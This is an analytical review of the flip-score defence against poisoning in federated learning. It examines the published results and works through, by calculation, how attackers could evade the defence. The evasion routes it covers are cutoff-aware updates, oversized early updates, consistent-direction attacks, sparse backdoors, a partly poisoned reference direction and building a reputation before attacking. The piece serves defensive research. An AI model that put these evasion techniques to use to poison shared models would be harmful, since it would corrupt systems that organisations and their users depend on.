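*Understanding and Detecting Convergence for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2020) points out that momentum complicates Pflug's test, because comparing successive steps is no longer the same as comparing successive gradients. Momentum complicates the flip score in the same way, because the score compares updates.

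The effect depends on who applies the momentum. If every client adds 0.9 times the last global update to its own step, all honest updates lean towards the reference. Even if the gradients were pure noise, honest clients would flip about 43 per cent of coordinates with 80 equally weighted clients, and about 25 per cent if the global update were as noisy as an average over four clients. A client that reversed its whole update would then be easier to spot. But if the last global update was poisoned, honest clients would carry part of the poison forward.

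If the server applies the momentum instead, the reference becomes an average over many rounds and contains less noise. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and a steady gradient, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.4. In the earlier case, this would raise the share of coordinates where the reference has the right sign from 58 per cent to about 81 per cent. However, the reference would also react more slowly when the honest direction changes.

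A modest but persistent difference in learning rate can deprive an honest client of almost all its weight. Suppose there are 100 honest clients whose scores vary by 30 per cent from round to round, and one uses a learning rate 10 per cent higher than the rest. Its scores would be 21 per cent higher on average. With c_max = 20, the server would penalise it in about 55 per cent of rounds, compared with 40 per cent for the others. With a decay factor of 0.99, its reputation would settle about 15 below theirs, leaving it with less than a millionth of a typical client's weight. Ranking clients by flipped share would prevent this.

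## What the published experiments measured

It is hard to predict how often honest clients' gradients flip sign in practice, so the measured accuracy of trained models is better evidence than the theory. Sharma and colleagues simulated all the clients on one computer. They trained four models, each on a different dataset, and let a fifth of the clients attack in every round.

| Dataset | Content | Model | Clients | Malicious | Rounds | Batch size |
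|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits, 10 classes | small image network | 100 | 20 | 500 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour images, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | 10 | 2 | 2,000 | 128 |
| Shakespeare | text, 100 classes | small recurrent network | 10 | 2 | 2,000 | 100 |
| FEMNIST | handwritten characters, 62 classes | image network | 35 | 7 | 2,000 | 32 |

The experiments simulated as many clients as the computer could handle, which is presumably why the CIFAR-10 experiment had only ten clients and two attackers. Every client took one local step in every round, the attackers saw all the honest updates, and c_max equaled the true number of malicious clients.

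### Results against the attacks of Fang and colleagues

The main table gives test accuracy in per cent, except for Shakespeare, where it gives the test loss and lower is better.

| Attack | Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Shakespeare (loss) | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averaging | 92.45 | 71.17 | 1.62 | 83.60 |
| None | Flip score | 92.52 | 66.92 | 1.64 | 83.58 |
| None | FABA | 91.77 | 69.94 | 1.76 | 82.69 |
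| None | FoolsGold | 91.20 | 70.71 | 1.63 | 83.80 |
| None | FLTrust | 87.70 | 68.08 | 1.62 | 82.72 |
| Full-Krum | Plain averaging | 82.97 | 39.68 | 1.62 | 29.87 |
| Full-Krum | Krum | 8.92 | 9.81 | 11.98 | 5.62 |
| Full-Krum | Bulyan | 10.14 | 13.24 | 9.23 | 9.91 |
| Full-Krum | Flip score | 87.73 | 61.26 | 1.64 | 80.19 |
| Full-Krum | FABA | 86.99 | 55.96 | 1.75 | 55.61 |
| Full-Krum | FoolsGold | 47.12 | 42.28 | 1.63 | 0.07 |
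| Full-Krum | FLTrust | 82.50 | 65.25 | 1.67 | 79.53 |
| Full-Trim | Plain averaging | 65.25 | 47.32 | 1.74 | 32.34 |
| Full-Trim | Trimmed mean | 36.36 | 55.25 | 3.28 | 13.03 |
| Full-Trim | Median | 28.37 | 50.54 | 3.30 | 45.6 |
| Full-Trim | Flip score | 90.55 | 67.65 | 1.66 | 82.51 |
| Full-Trim | FABA | 91.84 | 67.31 | 1.64 | 79.66 |
| Full-Trim | FoolsGold | 91.61 | 69.24 | 1.66 | 83.09 |
| Full-Trim | FLTrust | 34.20 | 64.23 | 1.68 | 79.28 |

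The rows for plain averaging show how much each attack reduces accuracy without a defence. On FEMNIST, each attack cuts accuracy from 84 per cent to about 30, and the flip score keeps it above 80. On CIFAR-10, the flip score recovers just under 70 per cent of the accuracy lost to Full-Krum and 85 per cent of the accuracy lost to Full-Trim.

The flip score does worst against Full-Krum on MNIST, where it recovers only half of a fairly small loss. This fits the client weights from the same experiment, which suggest that some malicious clients escaped penalties for a while. Full-Krum may be harder to catch because its updates are small. The attacker gives every coordinate roughly the same magnitude and shrinks that magnitude until Krum would choose the update. A small update can have an ordinary flip score even if all its signs are reversed.

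Krum and Bulyan do about as badly as random guessing on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But Full-Krum targets Krum, and Full-Trim the trimmed mean, so the fairer comparison is among the flip score, FABA, FoolsGold and FLTrust. (Sharma and colleagues tested attacks adapted to the flip score separately.)

The Shakespeare results are almost useless for comparing these four defences. Under plain averaging, the Full-Krum attack leaves the loss unchanged at 1.62, and the Full-Trim attack raises it only to 1.74. FABA's loss is higher than 1.74 even without an attack.

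FoolsGold's accuracy of 0.07 per cent on FEMNIST looks odd because it is far below the 1.6 per cent expected from random guessing among 62 characters. A model that always predicted one rare character could score that low, but the figure could also be a misprint.

### Is the flip score more consistent?

Sharma and colleagues compare defences across 12 combinations of dataset and attack, with no attack counted as one of the attack conditions. The flip score comes first or second in seven. They concede that this looks unpromising, but argue that the other defences win in some combinations and fail disastrously in others, while the flip score holds up in all 12.

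The flip score comes first three times, but this is weak evidence of an advantage. Its leads over the runner-up are 0.07, 0.74 and 0.66 percentage points, and neither *TESSERACT* nor *FLAIR* reports repeated runs or error bars. On CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy of 67 per cent has a standard error of about half a percentage point, not counting variation from training. The Full-Krum attack also causes sporadic spikes in the test loss, so the final accuracy can depend on the round in which training stops.

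The argument from consistency is much better. For each of the nine combinations that report accuracy, one can measure how far a defence falls short of the best result in that combination:

| Defence | Largest shortfall (points) | Average shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip score | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| FABA | 24.6 | 4.8 |
| FLTrust | 57.6 | 9.0 |
| FoolsGold | 80.1 | 16.2 |
| Plain averaging | 50.8 | 20.0 |

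The flip score is always close to the best result, while every alternative does badly at least once. Leaving out the Shakespeare dataset and the tests without an attack also makes the flip score look better, because it ranks first or second in five of the six remaining combinations.

However, FLTrust's poor showing depends on a single result, its 34.20 per cent on MNIST under Full-Trim. Without that result, its largest shortfall would be 5.2 points and its average 3.0, not far from the flip score's. There are reasons to doubt the MNIST result. FLTrust does much worse there than plain averaging, and it loses almost five points on MNIST even without an attack. Sharma and colleagues used a re-implementation of FLTrust and do not report the size of its clean dataset. A fault in the code or a poorly chosen dataset could explain the figure, although FLTrust may really be that vulnerable to this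 attack.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

Without an attack, accuracy with the flip score is 66.92 per cent on CIFAR-10, 4.25 points lower than with plain averaging and the lowest of the five methods. On MNIST and FEMNIST, it is practically the same as with plain averaging. Penalties on clients that each hold much of one class's data could plausibly account for the drop on CIFAR-10.

The flip score does better on CIFAR-10 under some attacks than with no attack. It reaches 67.65 per cent under Full-Trim and 69 to 70 per cent under the attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

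The penalties may explain part of this. The server penalises four of the ten clients in every round. If nobody attacks, each client is penalised in 40 per cent of rounds on average. If two clients attack and are penalised every round, the average for the eight honest clients falls to 25 per cent, and their weights may be slightly more even.

Alternatively, accuracy may vary by two or three points from run to run. In that case, the true loss of accuracy from the defence could be noticeably more or less than 4.25 points, and many of the differences between the better defences on CIFAR-10 would be too small to show which is better.

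### Stronger and weaker attacks

The attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr do far more damage to plain averaging. Sharma and colleagues tested them on two datasets, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Attacker knows the server's rule | MNIST, plain averaging | MNIST, flip score | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10.10 | 92.25 | 10.00 | 69.35 |
| Yes | 10.09 | 92.83 | 10.00 | 69.98 |

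In *FLAIR*'s tests, models trained with the flip score are about as accurate as they would be without an attack. This looks like the paper's strongest result, but the attack may be easy for the flip score to detect, because the *perturbation* that the attacker adds to the average honest update points in exactly the opposite direction to that update.

Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and that honest values at every coordinate have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the mean at every coordinate, the malicious update is about as far from the mean as a typical honest one. Each malicious client then sends −0.9 everywhere, and the plain average is

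0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1

The model therefore moves backwards as fast as it should have moved forwards. But if the reference direction is correct, each coordinate adds an average of 0.81 to a malicious client's flip score and only about 0.43 to an honest client's. The attackers rank highest because of the same size that makes the attack so damaging.

Sharma and colleagues report no results for two other perturbations that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe, one that reverses only the signs of the average update and one based on the standard deviation of the honest updates. Knowing about the flip score did not make the better-informed attacker more effective, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker used that knowledge. It also doesn't report how FABA, FoolsGold or FLTrust perform against these attacks, so the results show that the flip score works here but not that it works better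 than those defenses.

Label flipping is a much weaker attack. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the damage was too small to see in a plot of test accuracy, so those datasets could not be used to test the defence against it. On MNIST, both a targeted and an untargeted version did some damage, and Sharma and colleagues report that using the flip score removed that damage completely. They show this only in a plot of overall accuracy. Overall accuracy can stay high while a targeted attack succeeds, so a better measure for the targeted version would be how often the model misclassifies the images that the attacker chose.

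### More malicious clients

Sharma and colleagues tested when the defence fails by running the Full-Trim attack on MNIST and increasing the number of malicious clients to 49 out of 100. They report that accuracy was stable with up to 45 malicious clients and that the defence failed above that number.

The weighting rule probably explains the breakdown. With 49 malicious clients and c_max at 49, the server rewards only two clients per round. Even if it penalises every attacker in every round, the attackers hold about a third of the weight after ten rounds. With 45, they hold about 6 per cent. The reference direction also has to stay correct during these early rounds, which is harder when nearly half of the updates oppose it.

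The experiments don't support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the flip score tolerates more attackers than any previous defence. Sharma and colleagues argue that the other defences all failed with fewer than 30 per cent of clients malicious, but they report results for FoolsGold and FLTrust only at 20 per cent. On MNIST under Full-Trim, the setting of the sweep, FoolsGold and FABA both did better than the flip score at 20 per cent. Neither was included in the sweep, and FoolsGold might have tolerated as many attackers as the flip score.

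Of the three, Sharma and colleagues tested only FABA with 30 per cent attackers, using three other datasets: Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), Ch-MNIST (medical images of tissue) and the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data. FABA began to fail at that level, while the flip score held up. *TESSERACT* adds that FABA degrades much faster than the flip score as the share of attackers grows, but marks this as "result not shown". *FLAIR* repeats the claim without plotting FABA's performance across a range of attacker shares.

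The explanation given for FABA's failure is convincing. As the number of attackers grows, the mean that FABA uses to find outliers shifts towards the malicious updates. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, where 20 of 100 clients send −0.01 at every coordinate, a malicious update is about 1.6 from the overall mean and a typical honest one about 2.04. FABA would therefore discard honest updates first, and each removal would move the mean closer to the malicious ones.

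### How the tests compare with good practice

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences. About 40 per cent of the papers used single-step training, and close to half gave all clients the same mix of data. Thirty per cent relied mainly on MNIST. Almost 40 per cent tried only simple attacks, such as random noise or label flipping. The review does not cover *FLAIR*, but its criteria are useful for judging it. (Shejwalkar also co-wrote one of the attacks that the review recommends, though the case for testing against strong attacks does not depend on that.)

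*FLAIR* covers attacks well. It assumes attackers who see every honest update, and it tests against the attacks of both groups as well as adaptive ones. According to the review, over 95 per cent of papers did not test against the strongest attacks then available.

The main table covers text and image datasets, including FEMNIST, which was built for federated learning. But the sweep to 45 per cent, the test with uneven labels, the client weights and the label-flipping result are for MNIST only.

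#### Slow training

Khan and colleagues warn that MNIST is so easy that a model may resist attacks without much help from the defence. When they trained on MNIST with several local steps and the trimmed mean, accuracy reached 98.7 per cent in 50 rounds, and Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean reduced it only to 96.7. The same kind of attack reduced accuracy from 82 to 65 per cent on FEMNIST and from 82 to 50 on CIFAR-10.

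Training on MNIST was not robust in *FLAIR*, where the trimmed mean reached only 36.36 per cent accuracy under the Full-Trim attack. This differs from Khan and colleagues' result partly because their attacker knew only the data on its own clients. Slow training in *FLAIR* probably matters too, since plain averaging with one local step per round needed 500 rounds to reach 92.45 per cent without an attack. Khan and colleagues argue that slow training gives an attacker more time to do damage, so researchers should test defences with faster training methods.

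The MNIST results in *FLAIR* are therefore not open to the usual objection that the undefended model was never vulnerable. But the slow training may have caused some of that vulnerability, and using several local steps might have reduced the need for the defence.

#### How the data are divided

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues extend the review and examine more closely the method *FLAIR* uses to divide MNIST and CIFAR-10. That method gives all the clients in a group similar data. They recommend instead drawing each client's data from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which randomly divides a whole into shares and so gives clients different mixes and very different amounts.

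The choice makes a large difference under attack. They trained on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean and the attack of Fang and colleagues:

| Method of dividing the data | Accuracy, mildly uneven | Accuracy, very uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, as in *FLAIR* | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet | 80% | 59% |

Without an attack, both methods gave between 84 and 89 per cent. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates are more spread out under the Dirichlet division, which makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. This might affect the flip score less than the trimmed mean, because the flip score uses signs as well as sizes, or more, because its errors carry over from round to round.

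The FEMNIST split divides the characters by writer, which should make it more realistic, but *FLAIR* has only 35 clients for a dataset of about 805,000 images and doesn't explain how many writers each client represents. If it used all the images, each client would have about 23,000. The average writer contributed about 200 images in the version that Khan and colleagues describe, so each client would combine the work of more than a hundred people. Such clients would be much more alike than individual phone users are.

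#### Scale and measures of success

The setup in all of *FLAIR*'s experiments resembles a small group of organisations that all take part in every round. Only 24 per cent of the papers in Khan and colleagues' survey tested the other common setting, in which the server draws a few devices from a very large population. Khan and colleagues consider two defences incompatible with that setting because they rely on clients' past updates, and each device takes part too rarely. Reputations based on flip scores have a similar weakness.

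Such systems may also have less need for a defence. In a test on a language dataset with over 300,000 users, an attack by fewer than 2 per cent of clients had no effect on plain averaging.

*FLAIR* reports only the global model's accuracy or loss on a common test set. These measures can hide low accuracy for some clients or classes, which is a particular problem for a defence that may take weight away from honest clients with unusual data. When Khan and colleagues trained on FEMNIST using the trimmed mean under attack, the global model reached 66 per cent accuracy, but accuracy was lower on most individual clients' data. In another test, they removed 90 per cent of the images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Overall accuracy was 68 per cent, close to the 71 per cent with balanced data, but accuracy averaged over the classes was only 52 per cent.

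That second distortion should affect FEMNIST more than MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose classes are balanced. Even with balanced classes, an average can hide poor performance on a particular class or client. *FLAIR* does not report results for individual clients, and only 4 per cent of the papers in the survey do.

### Independent checks

*FLAIR* reuses the main table of *TESSERACT* but lists 510,000 parameters for the MNIST network, compared with 270,000 in *TESSERACT*. If the network scans images through windows of 3 × 3 pixels, the layers that Sharma and colleagues describe give the smaller number without padding at the edges of the image and the larger number with it. *FLAIR* may have corrected the count, or it may describe a slightly different network from the one that produced the results.

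A limited search found no independent replication of these experiments and no later paper that uses FLAIR as a baseline, though some may exist. Sharma and colleagues released their code, and each experiment fits on a single 16 GB graphics card. Repeating the experiments in the main table with several random seeds should therefore take fairly little compute, and would show which of the small differences are real.

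## Attacks that the flip score misses

Sharma and colleagues claim that their defence is secure by design because an untargeted attack must move the model away from its optimum, doing so always takes coordinated reversals by several clients, and the defence prevents those reversals.

The second step is wrong, because a model can also overshoot the optimum. Suppose a model has one parameter, now at 1, and the loss is lowest at 0. Four honest clients send updates of −0.1 and a fifth sends −30. If the parameter also fell in the last round, none of the five updates contains a flip, yet a plain average would move the parameter to about −5. Even if the fifth client had a weight of only 0.10, like the penalised clients in the earlier five-client example, the parameter would end up at about −2, twice as far from the optimum as before. *FLAIR* itself notes that a single client can defeat plain averaging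 by sending an exaggerated update.

An attacker can also oppose the honest clients without producing flips, because the server compares updates with the last global update rather than the current honest direction. The two directions agree only if the last update was honest and the honest gradients have kept their signs since.

The third step is also too strong, because the server accepts any reversal that leaves a client in the middle of the ranking. In their slides, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stealthy attacks remain possible and claim only that these affect the model less. That claim is much easier to defend than the one in the paper, but it leaves open how much smaller the effect is.

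### Attackers who know the cutoffs

*FLAIR* tests this with attackers who know the defence, including the lower and upper flip-score cutoffs that the server used to penalise clients in the previous round. The attackers start from one of Fang and colleagues' attacks and drop some of their reversals until their scores fall below the previous round's upper cutoff. In a second version, they also work together, with some clients trying to make up for the reversals that others dropped. In the third and strongest version, they also take their own reputation weights into account when they coordinate.

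Against the strongest version, accuracy on MNIST reached about 90 per cent, compared with 92.45 per cent without an attack. The ordinary Full-Trim attack had left it at 90.55 per cent, so knowing the defence gained the attackers almost nothing. Under plain averaging, the ordinary attack reduced accuracy to around 58 per cent. (The main table gives 65.25 per cent for what appears to be the same experiment, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs.)

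Sharma and colleagues offer three explanations for the attackers' failure:

- An attacker that reverses less does less harm.
- The attackers have unequal weights, so their updates do not add up to the attack they planned.
- The cutoffs move, so an update that would have passed in the last round may not pass in this one.

The strongest version removes the second obstacle, and they credit its failure to the other two.

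The third explanation is the least reassuring, because cutoffs rise as well as fall. If honest clients' scores differ by about 30 per cent, the upper cutoff would vary by only about 5 per cent from round to round, ignoring changes that affect all clients alike. An attacker that kept its score modestly below the usual cutoff would usually stay below it.

A client that avoids both cutoffs also earns a reward. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, c_max is 20, and the malicious clients always rank in the middle. All 40 penalties in each round then fall on honest clients, and after ten rounds the attackers hold about 91 per cent of the weight. Accuracy of 90 per cent therefore means that either the server still penalised the attackers often or their updates had become nearly harmless. The paper doesn't report the attackers' weights in these tests, so it's unclear which happened.

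Results for the strongest version cover only MNIST, with a fifth of the clients malicious. All three versions are older attacks with an added limit on sign reversals, and none was designed from the start to do the most harm possible at a given flip score.

### What an accepted update can do

The first explanation, that less reversal means less harm, is correct for the part of the update that the flip score measures. Split a client's update into a reversed part r, which contains the coordinates that disagree with the reference direction, and an aligned part a, which contains the rest. The two parts share no coordinates, so

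‖update‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖a‖² and flip score = ‖r‖²

If the upper cutoff is τ, an update that scores below it has a reversed part r with ‖r‖ ≤ √τ. Malicious clients with a combined weight of P can therefore push the model against the reference direction by at most P√τ in one round. The score does not depend on the aligned part of the update, which can have any length.

The protection that the limit on r gives depends on how noisy the honest updates are, because honest clients largely determine τ. In the earlier model of a mean plus noise with standard deviation σ, the average honest score is about 0.075σ² per coordinate if the mean is as large as σ. A malicious client with the same score can push back by 0.27σ at every coordinate. If 20 of 100 equally weighted clients do this, they subtract 0.055σ from the honest clients' contribution of 0.8σ, which slows training by about 7 per cent.

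If the mean is only a tenth of σ, the honest score is about 0.43σ² per coordinate and the same limit allows a push of 0.65σ. The twenty malicious clients then contribute 0.13σ against the honest clients' 0.08σ, and the model moves backwards. So avoiding detection weakens an attack a lot early in training, but perhaps very little near convergence, when the honest gradients are mostly noise. The test on MNIST ran for 500 rounds at a low learning rate, so conditions probably favoured the defence for most of it.

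### Very large updates

The lack of a limit on update length matters most in the first few rounds, when reputations are still close together. The first ranking depends only on length, so an enormous update ranks highest and the server penalises its sender. But with 100 clients and c_max = 20, a penalised client still has a weight of 0.0049, about half an equal share. If its update is 1,000 times as long as a typical honest one, it moves the model by 4.9 times the length of an honest update and determines most of the next reference direction.

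After ten penalties in a row, the same client would move the model by about half a per cent of an honest update's length. Reputation therefore eventually protects against very large updates, but one round may be enough to ruin the model. A server that dropped penalised clients altogether would be safe in the first round but not in later ones, because the size of the aligned part of an update does not affect the client's rank.

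*Norm clipping* closes this gap. The server chooses a maximum length B, such as the median length of the updates, and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction. Clients with a combined weight of P can move the model by at most P × B in a round, whatever their flip scores. The client with a weight of 0.0049 could move it by about 0.5 per cent of B. *FLAIR* does not include this step, though it would be easy to add.

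*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested norm clipping against backdoors. The benchmark covers 17 defences but not the flip score. The table gives the percentage of inputs carrying the attacker's trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker intended. In the single-round attack, all malicious clients send scaled-up updates at once. In the repeated attack, they take part whenever the server happens to select them.

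| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, scaled up | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |

Clipping almost completely stops a single large malicious update but does little against many small ones. If attackers hold a share P of the weight and each update is clipped to length B, they can still move the model by up to P × B × T over T rounds. With a fifth of the weight for 500 rounds, they could move it by up to 100 times the maximum length of a single update.

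### Harm that keeps one direction

Attackers come close to that total only if their updates point the same way in every round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025) reports that malicious updates with a consistent direction broke eight defences, including norm clipping. The paper did not test the flip score.

They also measured how consistent an older attack is. On MNIST, with the trimmed mean as the defence, malicious clients using an attack by Fang and colleagues reversed about 10 per cent of their own gradient signs from one round to the next during roughly the first 1,000 rounds. The figure later rose above 40 per cent, and the model recovered because the malicious updates largely cancelled each other out. Sharma and colleagues tested their defence against this older kind of attack, so their results may not hold for more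 consistent attacks.

The flip score's ability to catch a persistent attacker seems to depend on the stage of training. The following estimate is an inference from the model of mean and noise, not a published result. If the attackers' direction is unrelated to the honest one and their values are about as large as the honest noise, about half of each malicious update has the opposite sign to the reference. Early in training, when the honest mean is as large as the noise, a malicious client would score nearly seven times as high as an honest one, and the server would soon reduce its weight to almost nothing.

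Suppose attackers still hold a fifth of the weight when the model has almost converged. As they push it away from the optimum, the honest gradients grow and pull it back. The two balance when the honest mean reaches a quarter of the noise standard deviation σ, because the honest clients' weighted pull, 0.8 × 0.25σ, then equals the attackers' push of 0.2σ. After that, the global update averages zero and its signs are noise, so honest and malicious clients both flip about half of their coordinates. Honest clients score slightly higher, at 0.53σ² per coordinate compared with 0.50σ², because their gradients also include the pull back towards the optimum.

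The model would stay away from its optimum while the ranking looked normal. That distance could be large in flat directions, where the model has to move a long way before the honest gradients grow.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are harder to carry out when the clients are a few verified institutions, such as banks and hospitals. Their experiments assume an attacker who adds fake clients to an open system, one for every five real clients. Among verified institutions, an attacker would have to take over real members.

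### Backdoors

The flip score can miss a backdoor attack, because the attacker wants the model to keep working normally and so has no reason to oppose most of the honest update. The malicious client can train on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and the two may conflict at few coordinates or only where the honest values are small. *FLAIR* makes its claim about untargeted attacks, so a backdoor, which is targeted, does not contradict it, but backdoors matter to anyone who would rely on the flip score as the only defence.

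*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* describes an attack that manipulates only a small fraction of an update's coordinates to stay hidden. Suppose a client computes an honest update and then reverses 1 per cent of its coordinates, chosen regardless of size. When the honest mean is as large as the noise, the client's score rises by about 25 per cent, which the server might notice over many rounds. When the mean is a tenth of the noise, the score rises by only 0.4 per cent, far less than the differences between honest clients. An attack that strengthened coordinates in their existing direction would not raise the score at all.

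The published evidence on backdoors comes from tests of other defences. Dao and colleagues found that the trimmed mean and the median did not reliably stop repeated backdoor attacks. They attribute this to malicious updates differing little from honest ones when only part of the training data is poisoned. In their tests, the attacker controlled 10 per cent of the clients and poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each batch. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 82.6 per cent of inputs with the trimmed mean and 59.5 per cent with the median, compared with 58.2 per cent under plain averaging.

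These defences examine the values at each coordinate, whereas the flip score adds up reversals over the whole update, so the numerical results don't carry over to the flip score. The same explanation probably applies, though, since a client whose update is mostly honest will also have a flip score close to an honest client's. The timing also makes detection harder, because Dao and colleagues begin their attacks after the model has converged, when the flip scores of honest and malicious clients differ least.

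### A poisoned reference direction

If attackers control the global update for one round, the next reference direction matches the poisoned direction, and honest clients get the high scores. Sharma and colleagues rely on the lower cut in this case, because attackers who continue in the poisoned direction get the lowest scores.

The lower cut works when the reference is almost entirely poisoned. In the noisy example where accepted updates push the model backwards, most signs of the next reference would match those of the poisoned updates. If the attack continued, the poisoned updates would rank lowest, and the lower cut would catch them as long as c does not exceed c_max.

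It works less well when the reference is only partly poisoned. Suppose that reversed coordinates make up 4 per cent of an honest update's squared length when the reference is correct. An attacker that sends the opposite of an honest update would then have a flipped share of 96 per cent. Now let the attackers reverse a share q of the reference, measured by the squared size of the honest values there and spread evenly over flipped and unflipped coordinates. The shares become

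honest: 0.04 + 0.92q

malicious: 0.96 − 0.92q

The attackers are at the top at q = 0 and at the bottom at q = 1. At q = 0.5 both groups have a share of 50 per cent, so neither cut can separate them.

No published experiment tests a reference that stays near this point. Attackers might find it hard to keep the reference there, but they may not need to, because by the earlier estimate noise alone can leave only 58 per cent of the reference signs correct near convergence when a few honest clients hold most of the weight.

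The adaptive tests also show that the lower cut can miss attackers. Sharma and colleagues expected their stealthier attackers to poison the model only partly and therefore to stay out of the low end of the ranking, and they report that their experiments confirmed this. In such rounds, honest clients receive the penalties for low scores.

### Clients that start honest and attack later

Sharma and colleagues recommend using the defence from the first round, but every malicious client in their experiments also attacks from the first round. A client could instead behave honestly until it has built up a high reputation, then attack. *FLAIR* reports no test of this attack, so the calculations below show how the reputation rule would respond.

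When nobody attacks, a client's expected reputation stays at zero, however long it behaves well. If it then starts attacking and the server penalises it every time, after ten rounds its reputation is about 7.2 below the average honest client's, the same gap as for a client that attacked from the start.

Chance can give some clients much more weight than others, though. With a decay factor of 0.99, reputations in the honest period have a standard deviation of about 3.5. A client two standard deviations above the average has a reputation of +7 and about 1,100 times the weight of an average client. It would take nine consecutive penalties to bring it down to the average honest client's weight. An attacker that knew its clients' weights could wait to begin until those weights were high.

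The worst case is a client that ranks in the middle more regularly than honest clients do. The table compares 20 attackers who start attacking in the first round with 20 who rank in the middle for ten rounds before attacking. Once they attack, the server penalises all attackers in both groups in every round.

| Rounds of attack | Attackers' share of the weight, attacking at once | Attackers' share after ten rounds in the middle |
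|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 91% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

Over the ten rounds of attack, the shares add up to about 0.18 for the first group and 2.4 for the second, compared with 2.0 under plain averaging. Ten well-chosen quiet rounds would therefore more than cancel the defence's benefit during the next ten. Few attackers could rank in the middle every time, because the cutoffs move, so 91 per cent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

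Both columns also assume that the server recognises the attack immediately. If the attack begins near convergence and the server penalises malicious clients in 60 per cent of rounds and honest ones in 35 per cent, the average gap in reputation after ten rounds is only 2.4, so a malicious client that started level with the honest ones would still have about a tenth of a typical honest client's weight. If training stopped soon afterwards, the honest clients would have little time to repair the damage.

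The closest published evidence again comes from Dao and colleagues. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the defence ran for 300 rounds before the attacks began. One of the defences they tested, FLDetector, looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. It caught only 20 per cent of the malicious updates, and 60 per cent of the updates it flagged were honest. But they did not run the same attacks from the first round, so their results don't show how much of this failure was due to the late start.

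## Other defences that use signs or past rounds

The flip score is reliable only if honest clients rarely reverse large coordinates of the last global update. Other defences make different assumptions about honest clients because they compare an update with, for example, the other updates in the same round or a forecast from earlier rounds.

SignGuard, the robust learning rate and AlignIns use signs. FLDetector, FLANDERS and client momentum use past rounds. GShield learns at the start of training what honest updates look like. The model stability defence makes the model less sensitive to bad updates rather than detecting them.

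| Defence | Compares an update with | Measures | Assumes that honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip score | the last global update | squared size of reversed coordinates | rarely reverse large coordinates |
| SignGuard | other updates in the round | shares of positive, negative and zero values; length | form the largest cluster |
| Robust learning rate | other updates in the round | net count of signs at each coordinate | mostly agree on signs |
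| AlignIns | the overall direction and the majority signs | alignment with both | are aligned to a similar degree |
| FLDetector | a prediction from the client's past | distance from the prediction | change predictably, with similar curvature |
| FLANDERS | a forecast from all clients' past models | distance from the forecast | are more predictable than attackers |
| Client momentum with centred clipping | the last combined update | distance | are a majority with similar data |
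| GShield | a profile from early rounds | similarity of last-layer gradients | are alone at first and keep fitting the profile |
| Model stability defence | nothing | sensitivity of the model, during training | are a majority and add a penalty to their loss |

### Signs within one round

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed SignGuard a month before *TESSERACT* appeared. The server picks a random tenth of the coordinates and calculates the shares of each client's values at those coordinates that are positive, negative and zero. A clustering algorithm groups clients with similar shares, and the server trusts the largest group. It also discards any update shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times the median. Among the updates that remain, it shortens those longer than the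 median to the median length, then averages them all. SignGuard keeps no record of individual clients and works without a count of the malicious ones, as long as they are a minority.

Counting signs works well against an attack called *Little is Enough*. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values at each coordinate and sends the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation, 0.3 in these tests. The malicious update stays close to the honest ones, but it shifts every coordinate in the same direction and turns many slightly positive values negative. If the means varied around zero from coordinate to coordinate, with a spread half as large as the standard deviation between honest clients, only about 27 per cent of the malicious values would be positive, compared with half of an honest client's.

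On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 56 per cent accuracy under this attack and SignGuard reached 93 per cent, almost the same as plain averaging without an attack. But Xu and colleagues report the highest accuracy at any point in training, which could hide a later collapse in accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues do not report testing the flip score against *Little is Enough*. In the example above, the lower cut would probably catch this attack. The malicious update contains no noise, so its flip score would be about a fortieth of an honest client's if the reference direction is correct, and about a quarter if it is random.

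SignGuard's weakness is that it ignores which coordinates are positive. If half of an update's values are positive and half negative, reversing every sign leaves the shares unchanged. ResNet-18's gradients are nearly balanced in this way. When attackers reversed their gradients, SignGuard accepted 39 per cent of the malicious gradients and only 69 per cent of the honest ones. The flip score would detect this attack easily as long as the honest direction is steady.

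Xu and colleagues therefore tested a variant that also uses cosine similarity. They suggest comparing each gradient with the other clients' gradients or, to save computation, with the previous round's global gradient, which is close to the flip score's reference. The variant accepted only 10 per cent of the reversed gradients and 76 per cent of the honest ones. Under *Little is Enough*, it accepted only 77 per cent of honest gradients, while plain SignGuard accepted 95 per cent.

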